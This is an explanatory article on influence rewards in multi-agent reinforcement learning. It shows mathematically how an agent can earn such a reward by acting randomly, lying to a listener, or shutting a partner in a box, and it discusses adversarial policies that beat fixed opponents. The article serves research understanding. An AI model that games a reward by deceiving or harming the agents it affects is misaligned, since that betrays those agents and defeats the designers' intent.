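# How agents can game rewards for influencing other agents

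## What an influence reward measures

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, and each one's results depend on what the others do. Designers sometimes add their own reward to the one the environment supplies. An influence reward is an added reward that one agent, the influencer, receives for changing the behaviour of another, the listener.

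*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018; published at ICML 2019) sets out a formula that later work keeps returning to. The formula measures how much an influencer changes a listener's behaviour. It has no term for whether the change benefits the listener, the influencer or anyone else, and an agent can exploit that omission.

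### Policies, rewards and bits

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Usually, the policy assigns a probability to each available action based on what the agent currently observes, such as 70% to stepping left and 30% to standing still. The task reward, also called the extrinsic reward, comes from the environment or the assigned task, such as one point per apple. An agent learns to increase its return, which is the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. Jaques and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so an apple 100 steps away was worth about 0.37 of an apple now.

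The remaining quantities come from information theory, and an invented example, the two-door game, illustrates them. A prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. A speaker sees the prize and announces "left" or "right", always truthfully. A listener who cannot see the prize hears the announcement, then opens the named door 90% of the time and the other door 10% of the time. The listener therefore wins 90% of the time, compared with 50% for someone guessing.

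Entropy measures how unpredictable a random choice is. The formula is

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of outcome x and the sum runs over all outcomes. Base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, and so does the position of the prize. A choice that comes out one way nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, and a certainty has none.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution p is from another, q:

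D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂ ( p(x) / q(x) ).

The divergence between two distributions compares the probabilities they give each outcome. It is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, averaged over outcomes using the first distribution. It is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise. If an onlooker expects the listener to open each door half the time, but the listener will choose left with probability 0.9, the divergence between the real distribution and the expected one is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits.

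Mutual information is how many bits one variable tells you about another. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, write it in the standard way, as the entropy of one variable minus the entropy that remains once you know the other, so it can never exceed the entropy of either variable. Before the announcement, the listener's choice of door is as uncertain to an onlooker as a fair coin flip, with one bit of entropy. After the announcement, 0.469 bits remain. The difference is 0.531 bits, which necessarily equals the divergence above.

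### From counterfactual actions to a reward

Jaques and colleagues give the influencer a combined reward at each step:

r = αe + βc.

Here e is the task reward, weighted by α, and c is the influence reward, weighted by β. A trial-and-error search for good weights gave best values of β that differed more than thirtyfold between set-ups.

Here k is the influencer's action, j is the listener's action, and s is the listener's situation, meaning its view of the environment and the contents of its memory. In the simplest set-up, the influencer acts first and the listener's policy takes that action as an input. Given the action the influencer took, the policy gives a distribution over the listener's next action, p(j | k, s).

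The next step is to replace the influencer's action with each of several counterfactual actions (ones it could have taken but did not), keeping the listener's view and memory the same, and record the distribution over actions that the listener's policy gives each time. Everything else is held fixed because otherwise two agents who both react to the same apple would seem to be influencing each other.

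Averaging these distributions gives the marginal policy, the listener's behaviour with the influencer's choice averaged out:

p(j | s) = Σ p(j | k′, s) p(k′ | s),

where the sum runs over every action k′ that the influencer might have taken. The weights p(k′ | s) are the influencer's own probabilities for those actions. An action that the influencer almost never takes contributes almost nothing to the average.

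The influence reward is the KL divergence between the listener's actual distribution and the marginal policy:

c = D( p(j | k, s) ‖ p(j | s) ).

If there are several listeners, the influencer receives the sum of the divergences. An action that leaves every listener doing what it would have done anyway earns no reward.

In the two-door game, the speaker is the influencer. Suppose the prize is on the left and the speaker announces "left". The listener then chooses left with 90% probability and right with 10%. If the speaker had announced "right", these probabilities would have been reversed. The speaker makes each announcement half the time, so the listener's marginal policy is 50/50, and the divergence between 90/10 and 50/50 is the 0.531 bits already worked out. By symmetry, the figure is the same when the prize is on the right. The speaker therefore receives an influence reward of 0.531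 bits every round, and the listener wins 90% of the rounds.

### Why the average is a mutual information

The proof takes two lines. By definition, and with the situation s held fixed throughout, the mutual information between the two actions is

I(K; J) = Σ p(k, j) log₂ ( p(k, j) / ( p(k) p(j) ) ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of actions. The probability of a pair is the probability of the influencer's action times the probability of the listener's action given that one, so p(k, j) = p(k) p(j | k). Substitute this, cancel p(k) inside the logarithm, and sum over the listener's actions first:

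I(K; J) = Σ p(k) D( p(j | k) ‖ p(j) ).

The divergence on the right is the influence reward for action k. The sum averages this reward over the influencer's actions, weighting each action by how often the influencer takes it. The influencer's average reward under its own policy is therefore the mutual information between its actions and the listener's.

Jaques and colleagues could therefore have used the mutual information itself as the reward. They chose the divergence for each action because it shows the influencer which of its actions moved the listener, which makes learning easier. They caution that the identity concerns the expected value of the reward, and that whether training drives agents towards high mutual information depends on how learning goes.

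The results held up under other ways of comparing the two distributions. One alternative, pointwise mutual information, takes the logarithm of p(j | k) / p(j) for the single action that the listener took, and its average is again the mutual information. Another, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a symmetrical version of the KL divergence, and its average is a different quantity. The best simple influencers used the pointwise measure in one of the two test games and the Jensen–Shannon divergence in the other, where the average reward is therefore not strictly the mutual information.

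The averaging step is easy to alter without noticing. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) uses the influence reward as one of three terms in a reward meant to get agents exploring together. Its agents influence one another through messages, and its counterfactual average gives equal weight to every possible message except the one the agent sent. In the two-door game, this method compares 90/10 with 10/90 and gives 2.54 bits, although the announcement can carry only one bit. The number still reflects how much the listener's choice depends on the message, but it is no longer a mutual information, so the entropy ceiling no longer holds.

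### Cooperation without seeing other agents' rewards

Selfish learners often fail to cooperate even when cooperation would leave all of them better off, and earlier remedies needed information that an agent would not normally have. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues penalised agents whose rewards differed too much from those of the group, a method called inequity aversion. It works only if each agent can see the others' rewards. Other methods relied on a central controller during training, or on rewards that the designers had written by hand for one environment. Jaques and colleagues wanted a reward that would let agents learn independently, only by watching what the others did.

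They argue for influence in particular because coordination seems to require it, since two agents that move an object together have to respond to each other. They also present the influence reward as a social form of empowerment, an older idea in which a single agent seeks high mutual information between its actions and the future state of its environment. But influence does not imply coordination. They acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence another in a non-cooperative way, and that the outcome may depend on the environment and on the balance between α and β.

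Researchers are still pursuing the same goal in other ways. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) describes agents that use a model of their own reward to estimate other agents' rewards. The estimate is correct only when all the agents value the same events in the same way, which the influence reward does not require.

### Two games and three versions

The test games, Cleanup and Harvest, are sequential social dilemmas, which are games played over many steps where selfish play earns an agent more at first but the whole group does better if everyone cooperates. Five agents move about a grid and earn one point for each apple they collect. In Cleanup, the apples grow in an orchard only while a river some distance away stays clean enough. Cleaning the river earns nothing, so each agent would rather pick apples while another cleans. In Harvest, an apple grows back faster when more apples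 remain near it, and regrowth stops for good if no apple is left within three squares (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*). In either game, an agent can also give up one point to fire a beam that takes fifty points from any agent it hits.

These games are small but still not easy. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) extended both with hidden rules that the players must discover, and tested teams of language models that included GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. In the paper's version of Harvest, every team eventually exhausted the apples.

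Jaques and colleagues built the influence reward into agents in three ways. In the basic version, listeners see the influencer's action before choosing their own, and the training program computes the reward directly from the listener's policy. Influencers and listeners must be separate groups because two agents cannot both move first. In the message version, each agent also emits a symbol at every step, which the others receive one step later. The influence reward trains only the part of the agent that picks symbols, and task reward alone trains the part that moves around the grid. Jaques and colleagues therefore expected listeners to heed only messages that helped them.

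In the third version, agents don't need access to each other's policies. Each agent trains a model to predict the other agents' next actions from their previous actions and the agent's own view of the grid. The agent feeds its counterfactual actions into this model and computes its influence reward from the predictions. Because the predictions are less accurate for agents out of view, the reward counts influence on another agent only while that agent is in view.

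The table gives all agents' combined task reward at the end of training. A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) is the ordinary learning algorithm without any influence reward.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C baseline | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (sees others' rewards) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic version | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence, messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

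All six influence scores beat the baseline, one of them by more than a factor of four. Agents that could see one another's actions but received no influence reward also beat the baseline, but they scored lower than the influencers, so the reward itself seems to explain part of the improvement. Against inequity aversion, influence scored higher in three comparisons and lower in three, which is still respectable for agents that never see each other's rewards. No version scored higher in both games.

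The reported scores are for the best settings found by a random search, with five random seeds each. In Harvest, the researchers also excluded any run in which one agent failed to learn to collect apples, because the apples last longer with one fewer agent eating them, which makes the score misleadingly high. When they repeated the comparison with the group's score penalized for inequality between agents, the influence versions still scored higher than their baselines.

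How the influencers earned their reward is more informative than how much they earned. In one Cleanup run with a single influencer, that agent moved only to get apples and otherwise stood still, while the other agents wandered around waiting. An agent that could not see the orchard could therefore infer from the influencer's movement whether any apples had grown, and the influence reward was high when it could do so. This resembles the two-door game, in which a speaker knows something and a listener benefits from acting on it.

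A smaller experiment shows the mechanism more clearly. One agent starts locked in a box, and another can either open the box or eat from an endless supply of apples outside. Trained A3C agents never opened the box. Agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, and the influence reward spiked when they did. The freed agent can do many new things, so its behaviour changes a great deal. The influence reward measured that change and did not count the apples the freed agent went on to eat.

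### The reward in recent work

The 2019 influence reward is still a common baseline. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests it on Predator Prey, a simulated chase in which a team of agents shares one reward. With five agents, the ordinary learner finished with a return of 34.1 and the learner with the influence reward finished with 42.9. With ten agents, the returns were 15.3 and 26.8. On a second task, in which agents spread out to cover landmarks, the gain was too small to separate from the variation between runs. *MAGIC*'s own method, which looks several steps ahead and discounts influence that does not help the team, reached 57.6 with five agents and 51.2 with ten on Predator Prey. So the original influence reward can help when agents share a goal, and a more selective measure can help more. Yu and colleagues explain in their introduction that an agent can strongly affect its teammates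 and still lower the team's return.

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) describe the influence reward as one an agent earns for its causal effect on others' actions, whether or not that effect benefits the agent or those it influences.

The same quantity can also be measured without anyone optimising it. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of language models that pass text to one another, and computes the mutual information between a message and the response of the model that reads it. A value near zero indicates that the second model is ignoring the first. This use gives a model no reason to push the number up, but an influence reward does. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn about taking that step with their own measure, which is intended for monitoring how much control people keep over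 a deployed system: "Rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement."

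## Why random behaviour can earn influence reward

In the two-door game, a speaker that always announces "left" earns no influence reward under the standard formula. The listener's behaviour never departs from its average, because that average is taken over only one announcement. A speaker has to vary its announcements to earn anything, and varying them at random is enough. The influence reward therefore gives an agent an incentive to be unpredictable. The strength of this incentive depends on details of the calculation, which differ between versions of the reward.

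### The entropy ceiling

The average influence reward is a mutual information, so it cannot exceed the entropy of the influencer's actions. With two possible announcements, entropy is highest, at one bit, when the influencer makes each one half the time. If it makes one of them 90% of the time, the limit falls to 0.469 bits, and at 99% it falls to 0.081 bits.

A matching limit applies to each single action. The marginal policy is an average that includes the action the influencer took, with weight p(k). So for every response j, the marginal probability p(j) is at least p(k) × p(j | k). The ratio inside the logarithm of the KL divergence is then at most 1/p(k), which gives

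c ≤ log₂ ( 1 / p(k) ).

The right-hand side is the surprisal of the action, which is one bit for an action with probability one half and 3.32 bits for an action with probability one tenth. The reward reaches this limit when the listener's response fully reveals the influencer's action, as when the listener always opens the named door. The average surprisal over the influencer's actions is their entropy, which is the ceiling given earlier.

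The maximum influence reward rises with the number of signals an agent can send. In the message version that Jaques and colleagues trained, the best settings gave agents nine symbols in Cleanup and seven in Harvest. Each speaker had four listeners, and each listener could contribute at most 3.17 bits per step in Cleanup and 2.81 in Harvest. Only a speaker that used all its symbols equally often could reach these maximums. A speaker whose listeners ignore it earns zero, however random its messages are.

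### A coin in place of the truth

Suppose the speaker in the two-door game stops looking at the prize and tosses a fair coin to choose its announcement, while the listener keeps opening the named door 90% of the time. (A listener that learns might stop doing so.) The speaker still makes each announcement half the time and the listener responds as before, so every term in the formula keeps its value and the influence reward stays at 0.531 bits. The listener's wins fall from 90% to 50%, the same as guessing.

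In this game, a speaker who announces a door by coin flip earns the same influence reward as one who tells the truth. The prize is equally likely to be behind either door, so truthful announcements are already as varied as two announcements can be.

A speaker that tosses a coin earns more influence reward than a truthful one when the prize is usually behind the same door. Suppose the prize is behind the left door 90% of the time and the listener always opens the door the speaker names. A truthful speaker says "left" in 90% of rounds and earns 0.469 bits on average, and the listener wins every round. A speaker that tosses a coin earns 1 bit, but the listener wins only half the time. The listener would win 90% of rounds by ignoring the coin and always opening the left door.

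The speaker can earn the full bit while still telling the truth in some rounds. It could say "right" whenever the prize is on the right, and also in four out of nine rounds when the prize is on the left. The two announcements would then be equally common, and a listener that followed them would win 60% of the time. The listener can't do better while the speaker earns one bit, because the speaker must say "right" in half the rounds and the prize is on the right in only a tenth of them.

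Many useful signals take the same value almost all the time. A smoke alarm that sounded on one day in a thousand, always correctly, and that everyone obeyed would earn about 0.011 bits of influence reward a day. An alarm that sounded on a random half of all days would earn one bit a day, about 88 times as much, for as long as people kept obeying it.

### How learning drifts towards surprise

The rewards for single announcements show how a learning agent would shift from telling the truth to announcing a coin flip. In the lopsided game, each announcement earns exactly its surprisal. The truthful speaker earns 3.32 bits for "right", which it says 10% of the time, and 0.152 bits for "left", for an average of 0.469 bits. But "right" earns 3.32 bits wherever the prize is, so when the prize is on the left, the speaker earns about 22 times as much by naming the wrong door.

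Training therefore leads the speaker to say "right" more often. The reward for "right" falls as the word becomes more common. When the speaker says it in 30% of rounds, "right" earns 1.74 bits and "left" earns 0.51. At 50%, each earns one bit and the drift stops. If the speaker goes past 50%, "left" becomes the rarer word and earns more, so the drift reverses.

One might worry that this argument treats the reward as fixed while the speaker's own learning keeps changing it. The change turns out not to matter. When the speaker adjusts its probabilities slightly, its average reward Σ p(k) D( p(j | k) ‖ p(j) ) moves for two reasons: the weights p(k) shift, and each divergence shifts because the marginal policy p(j) has moved. Apart from a constant factor, the combined effect of the shifting divergences is

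−Σ p(k) Σ p(j | k) × dp(j) / p(j) = −Σ dp(j) = 0,

where dp(j) is the change in the marginal probability of response j. The sum is zero because the marginal probabilities always add up to one. A learner that treats each reward as a fixed number therefore climbs the slope of the mutual information itself, as long as the listener's policy stays put. An appendix to *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (2019) contains the same result for a related reward, which measures one agent's effect on the state that another agent reaches next.

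With a fully obedient listener, the influence reward is the same as an entropy bonus, which rewards random behaviour. Designers often add a small entropy bonus so that an agent keeps trying things early in training. In Jaques and colleagues' best setting for the model-of-others version in Cleanup, the entropy bonus had a coefficient of 0.00176 and the influence weight β was 0.620, about 350 times larger. If the listeners had obeyed perfectly, and both terms used the same logarithm, the influence reward would have pushed towards randomness about 350 times as hard as the entropy bonus. Real listeners respond to few of the actions they see, so the actual push was surely much weaker.

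Replacing the KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the best basic influencer in Cleanup used, weakens the incentive to act randomly but does not remove it. In the lopsided game, the truthful speaker earns 0.76 bits for the rare announcement and 0.05 for the common one, an average of 0.12. The speaker who flips a coin averages 0.31.

### Whose view the formula holds fixed

All these figures depend on whether the influence reward is averaged over the influencer's possible actions with or without knowledge of the prize. The same action may look random to someone who cannot see the prize and inevitable to someone who can.

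In the basic version, Jaques and colleagues hold the listener's view and memory fixed, so the weights on the counterfactual actions are the probabilities of the influencer's actions given what the listener can see. In the original two-door game, a listener who cannot see the prize considers a truthful announcement equally likely to name either door, so the speaker earns 0.531 bits.

In the model-of-others version, the formula instead holds the influencer's own view fixed, and that view includes the prize. A truthful speaker that sees the prize on the left says "left" with certainty, so the counterfactual "right" has a weight of zero. The marginal policy then equals the listener's actual policy, and the speaker earns no reward. This happens in every round, even though the listener wins 90% of them because of what the speaker tells it.

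If the speaker names the wrong door one time in ten, its average reward rises to 0.211 bits and the listener's wins fall to 82%. Most of that reward comes from the mistakes, since a wrong announcement earns 1.79 bits, about fifty times the 0.036 bits for a correct one. A speaker that chooses by coin flip earns the full 0.531 bits and leaves the listener winning 50% of the time. When the formula holds the influencer's own view fixed, only the part of its behaviour that its observations do not explain can earn reward.

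This matters for the Cleanup influencer whose movements showed the others whether apples had grown. Those movements depended on what the influencer could see. The run used the basic version, where the signal could earn reward. In the model-of-others version, an influencer that always followed the same rule would have earned nothing for the signal.

Yet the model-of-others version produced the best Cleanup score of any influence agent, 392. One explanation is that most of the gain didn't come from the influence reward. Jaques and colleagues also trained agents with the same predictive model but no influence reward, and these scored high in Cleanup too. The researchers suggest that learning to predict the others helped the agents cooperate. Policies in training are also never fully deterministic, so the agents would have received some influence reward anyway. Either way, the score is weak evidence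 that the agents earned the reward by conveying useful information.

*Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* instead holds the listener's state and action fixed and averages over both the states the influencer might be in and the actions it might take there. Under this rule, a truthful speaker gets credit for its information. However, the rule also requires estimating the probability of each influencer state given the listener's state. The influencer's action probabilities are much easier to get, since its network produces them at every step.

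The basic version is easy to implement incorrectly. Its formula uses the influencer's action probabilities given the listener's view, but the influencer's network outputs probabilities that depend on the influencer's own view. A programmer who plugs in that output computes a different quantity. Two programmers could each claim to follow the published formula, yet one program could reward a truthful speaker with 0.531 bits and the other could give the same speaker nothing.

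The README for timf34's copy of the public code, *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, gives no formula for the influence reward, so a researcher would have to read the source files to find out which probabilities weight the counterfactuals. The copy offers the model-of-others version as a training option. The results in the README come from untuned PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a different learning algorithm from the A3C in the paper), and it describes A3C as untested.

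### Which counterfactuals enter the average

A simpler method gives every possible action the same weight, instead of weighting each counterfactual action by how often the influencer takes it.

With equal weights, the influencer's own entropy no longer caps its reward. Suppose the speaker always says "left". The average now includes the listener's response to "right", which the speaker never says, so the listener's marginal policy is 50/50 while its actual policy is 90/10. The speaker earns 0.531 bits per round even though its signal carries no information. Kölle and colleagues use a rule that also leaves out the message the agent sent, and under that rule the constant speaker earns 2.536 bits, as much as a truthful one.

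The table compares three speakers in the original game under the four rules, with a listener that follows 90% of the time. Rewards are in bits per round.

| Rule for the average | Truthful speaker | Coin toss | Always "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's own frequencies, listener's view fixed | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Speaker's own frequencies, speaker's view fixed | 0 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Equal weights, all announcements | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
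| Equal weights, announcement made left out | 2.536 | 2.536 | 2.536 |
| *Listener's wins* | 90% | 50% | 50% |

Under three of the four rules, a speaker that sends random messages earns the same reward as a truthful one. Under the fourth, only random messages earn any reward. With equal weights, a speaker can earn as much by repeating itself as by sending random messages.

Leaving out the actual announcement also lets the reward grow without limit as the listener becomes more obedient. If the listener follows 99% of the time instead of 90%, the reward rises from 2.54 bits to 6.50. If the listener always follows, the formula divides by zero and the reward is infinite, so a working program would need a cap.

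Equal weights can also lead a speaker to favour one announcement for reasons unrelated to the prize. Suppose the listener obeys "left" 99% of the time and "right" only 60%. If the average covers both announcements, the speaker earns 0.456 bits for "left" and 0.267 for "right", so it learns to say "left" in every round. If the average leaves out the announcement the speaker made, the speaker earns 1.24 bits for "left" and 3.02 for "right", so it learns to say "right" in every round.

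### Rewards from poor estimates

So far the listener's responses have been known exactly. In practice the influencer often has to estimate them, and errors in the estimate can give it reward even when the listener ignores it completely.

In the simplest case, the influence reward is the mutual information between a speaker's announcements and a listener's choices, estimated from counts. The two play two rounds, and the listener opens one of two doors at random, ignoring the announcements. If the speaker says "left" once and "right" once, there is an even chance that the listener opens a different door each time. The announcements then correspond perfectly to the doors, so the estimate is one bit. If the listener opens the same door twice, the estimate is zero. The speaker therefore earns half a bit on average despite having no influence. A speaker that says "left" both times earns nothing,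 because its announcements don't vary.

The error shrinks with more data. A standard approximation of the average overestimate is (m − 1)(n − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits, for m signals, n responses and N observations. For nine symbols, eight listener actions and 100 observations, this is roughly 0.4 bits. The overestimate grows with the number of symbols in use, so an agent can inflate its reward by using all of them.

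Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) addressed this problem in *Wanting to be Understood*. They simulated two agents moving around a ring. An agent feels a buzz when it crosses the other agent, a fixed object or the other agent's "shadow", a decoy that follows that agent at a fixed distance. The reward is based on the mutual information between the crossings an agent causes and the crossings it then feels while standing still, with a matching term for the reverse order. The program estimates this from only the agent's last 20 short stretches of play. Such small counts would make the reward extremely sensitive and could strongly affect what the agents learned. They therefore added pseudo-counts, which are imaginary observations of every possible combination. In the two-round example, one pseudo-count per combination cuts the spurious one-bit reading to 0.082 bits, and the average from 0.5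 to 0.041.

The reward also favours change. The program computes the mutual information over all 20 stretches and again over the first 15, then rewards the agent with the difference. A pair of agents that keeps repeating one well-established exchange soon earns little, because the two values are about the same.

The model-of-others version replaces counts with a neural network, which can also be inaccurate. Jaques and colleagues warn that an inaccurate model makes the reward noisy. The model is likely to be least accurate for the influencer's rarest actions, because it has been trained on few examples of how others respond to them. If it wrongly predicts an unusual response, the influencer earns a large reward for a rare action that changes nothing. The error should correct itself in time, because each repetition adds a training example, but until then it adds to the incentive to do something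 unexpected.

The best-performing settings suggest that the predictive model's accuracy mattered. The best weight on training the model was 15.0 in Cleanup and 10.9 in Harvest for agents with the influence reward, compared with 1.3 in Cleanup and 1.7 in Harvest for agents that had the model but no influence reward. Jaques and colleagues also lengthened training from 300 million steps to 500 million to give the model time to learn.

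### The noisy television

Research on curiosity has a well-known version of this problem. A curiosity reward is meant to encourage exploration by rewarding an agent for encountering things it cannot predict. If the environment contains a television showing random static, the agent may stop in front of it for good, because static never becomes predictable. Kölle and colleagues describe this "noisy TV problem" in their paper combining curiosity with influence.

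A curious agent looks for a source of noise and watches it, whereas an influencer can produce the noise itself but needs other agents to react to it. If none do, the noise earns no influence reward, at least when the estimates are sound. The entropy ceiling also limits how much the influencer can earn per listener under the standard formula, while a curiosity reward based on prediction error has no comparable limit in general.

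A common remedy for the noisy TV problem is to reward progress in prediction instead of prediction error. Static then earns no reward, because the agent never gets better at predicting it. The reward that Fernando and colleagues use is similar because it depends on a rise in mutual information. It would not stop a speaker from starting to toss a coin, but it should stop the speaker from earning reward from the same coin indefinitely.

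Fernando and colleagues also trained agents on curiosity alone. Their curiosity reward rewarded an agent for correct predictions made with low confidence and, increasingly, for errors made with high confidence. Early in training the agents earned most of their reward by reducing errors, but they soon switched to creating situations in which they were confident and wrong. Apart from a brief period around 200 training iterations, they showed no preference for each other over the fixed object or the shadow, because a limited predictor can be wrong about almost anything. Agents with the influence reward did prefer each other. By iteration 1,500 they were crossing each other less often but earning more, and Fernando and colleagues conclude that systematic interaction earned more reward than random interaction.

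In that finding, an agent failed to earn influence reward when the relation between its moves and the other agent's responses was random. This does not show that random behaviour goes unrewarded. Like the coin-tossing speaker, an agent that chose its moves at random would still score well if its partner responded reliably to each one.

### What trained agents have done

No published experiment seems to show an agent that settled on random behaviour because of an influence reward. In the closest example, the Cleanup run with a single influencer, the influencer was more orderly than the other agents and got around using only two moves, turning left on the spot and stepping right. Under the ceiling, two moves limit an agent to one bit per listener per step, so this influencer gave up much of its potential reward.

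The message experiments in Cleanup come closer to a real test. In the best setting, the part of the agent that chose symbols received no task reward, so it would have lost none by sending random symbols. Jaques and colleagues measured how closely each speaker's symbols corresponded to its own actions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and agents with the influence reward were more consistent than agents without it. Random symbols would have scored poorly. But a speaker that always sent the same symbol would have scored at least 0.5, so the measure is better at detecting noise than at showing whether the messages were informative.

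These experiments might have missed the effect for several reasons. Jaques and colleagues raised the influence weight gradually, over 20 million to 350 million steps, so the agents had some time to learn the game before the full incentive applied. Random behaviour would also have lost the agents apples, except in that one message setting. The main results are group scores, which would not show whether an influencer's choices had become a little more random than the game required.

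A related system used a cruder shortcut. Jaques and colleagues describe 2018 work by Guckelsberger and colleagues, who built a video-game opponent that seeks high mutual information between its own actions and the player's future state. The opponent mostly just stayed near the player, which was an easy way to score. It computed its moves analytically rather than learning them, so its behaviour is weak evidence of where training would lead. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge a similar side effect in their own model-of-others version, where an agent earns influence reward only while the other agent is in view and so has a reason to stay close.

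Attempts to reproduce the main effect have been less clear-cut. *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Heemskerk, 2020) combined curiosity with an influence-style reward in Cleanup and Harvest, using PPO, and found no conclusive evidence that the added rewards changed the outcome. PPO failed in Harvest. Heemskerk did not tune the settings, so the result is weak evidence against the original findings, but these runs can't show whether the reward pushes agents towards random behaviour. A direct test would record the entropy of the influencer's policy as β rises, in a game where the truth is lopsided and the formula holds the influencer's own view fixed.

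## Why helpful and harmful influence can score the same

In the two-door game, a speaker that tosses a coin gives the listener nothing useful, but a speaker that always names the door without the prize is worse. The listener still opens the named door 90% of the time, so it wins 10% of rounds, compared with 50% for guessing and 90% with an honest speaker. The speaker still says each word half the time, so the listener's marginal policy is still 50/50, and its actual policy is still 90/10. The divergence between the two policies is 0.531 bits, so the dishonest speaker earns the same influence reward as the honest one.

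### A divergence has no sign

The KL divergence depends only on two lists of probabilities. Swapping the doors' names in both lists reorders the terms in the sum but doesn't change the total. The total is also never negative, so even a change that badly harms the listener can't produce a negative number. Exchanging the payoffs of the listener's actions can turn a game in which influence helps into one in which it hurts, but every influence reward stays the same as long as the policies do.

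The influence reward also stays at 0.531 bits if the speaker lies in a randomly chosen fraction q of rounds, because the two announcements remain equally common. The listener, however, wins 0.9 − 0.8q of the time, which falls from 90% to 10% as q goes from 0 to 1. When the formula holds the speaker's own view fixed, the reward does vary with q, but it is the same for q and 1 − q. For example, a speaker that lies in 10% of rounds earns 0.211 bits, the same as one that lies in 90%.

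The influence reward is the same whether the speaker lies or tells the truth, so any other incentive decides which it does. If the speaker also earns a hundredth of a point whenever the listener misses, it does best by always lying, however large the influence weight. If it earns that hundredth whenever the listener wins instead, it does best by telling the truth.

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) also argue, in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, that the KL divergence does not capture how an action distribution changes, so an agent cannot use it to steer others selectively towards better task returns. They instead measure influence as the change in another agent's expected return, which is positive when an action helped that agent and negative when it hurt.

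### What the box test rewarded

In the box experiment, the influencer freed its trapped partner in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps. Jaques and colleagues call the effect strong "and in this case, prosocial".

The influence reward depended only on the size of that effect, and the effect was good because of how the researchers had built the environment. The partner could reach apples only once it was out of the box, and the apples never ran out, so freeing it did not leave fewer for its rescuer.

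The layout can also be reversed, so that the partner starts outside the box and the influencer can shut it in. Suppose a free partner always walks and a shut-in partner always stands still. If the influencer shuts the box one time in ten, it earns 3.32 bits for shutting it and 0.152 for leaving it open, the same as for the rare and common announcements in the lopsided two-door game. Shutting the partner in therefore earns about 22 times as much as leaving it free. So the same reward that leads an agent to free a captive could lead it to capture an agent that is usually free.

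Jaques and colleagues caution that an agent may influence others "in a non-cooperative way", but they apply this only to influence through actions. They think it doesn't apply to messages, because a listener can ignore them.

In their two main games, an agent can influence others harmfully by firing the fining beam, if the others learn to keep clear of it. But each hit takes a total of 51 points from the group, so influencers that relied on the beam would have reduced the group's score. The scores rose, which suggests that the influencers mostly found other methods. The task reward probably helped, since it also gave the influencers in those runs a reason to collect apples.

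Shah and colleagues show that one information measure can produce opposite social results. They simulated two agents joined by a tendon, each seeking empowerment over its own future. Agents of similar strength cooperated, but when their strengths were unequal, one came to dominate the other. They also define an altruistic agent, which tries to increase another agent's empowerment. Such an agent would have a reason to open the box rather than shut it, which the influence reward does not provide.

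### Opponents that win by falling over

The liar in the two-door game relies on a listener that never changes its habits. AI systems' policies often stay fixed after training, and several experiments have tested what an agent can do to partners or opponents with fixed policies.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries to beat fixed opponents, called victims, in simulated robot sports. The games were zero-sum, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The victims had trained for at least 680 million steps against earlier versions of one another. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps and was rewarded only for winning, not for influence.

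In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while an adversarial one won 86% without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner, seeing this, fell over too, often without any contact.

Gleave and colleagues checked that the adversary was winning through what the runner saw by fixing the runner's reading of its opponent's position at a typical starting value. The blind runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78% of the time, but it beat the adversary 99% of the time. Seeing the opponent therefore helped the runner against the ordinary blocker and hurt it against the adversary. Extra information never hurts an ideal reasoner on average, but a trained network can react badly to it.

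The adversaries' movements looked random, but in the blocking game and in sumo wrestling, an opponent that actually moved at random won less than 1% of the time, as did one that exerted no control over its body. In a penalty shootout, these two simple opponents won between 30% and 50% of the time. Gleave and colleagues conclude that most victims coped with unusual observations that nobody had optimised against them. An agent that adds noise to collect influence reward would therefore not necessarily cause as much damage as the adversaries did, at least to victims of this kind.

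Gleave and colleagues recorded the activity inside the victims' networks and found that it differed more from normal play against an adversary than against any other opponent they tried. They did not calculate an influence reward for the adversaries, but a divergence measure would count a large shift in the victim's actions as influence, whether a skilful block or a confusing posture had caused it.

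Gleave and colleagues retrained the victim against its adversary, which cut that adversary's win rate to about 10%. They then trained new adversaries against the retrained victims, and these won at least as often as the first one had. The new adversaries tripped the runner by lying in its way, so the defence may have blocked the attacks that worked purely by confusing the victim.

The same weakness has turned up in KataGo, a leading Go program and a much stronger player. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) recounts how a later team trained adversaries that beat KataGo more than 97% of the time. The adversaries won by drawing it into serious blunders, though amateur players easily beat them.

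### One teammate against the rest

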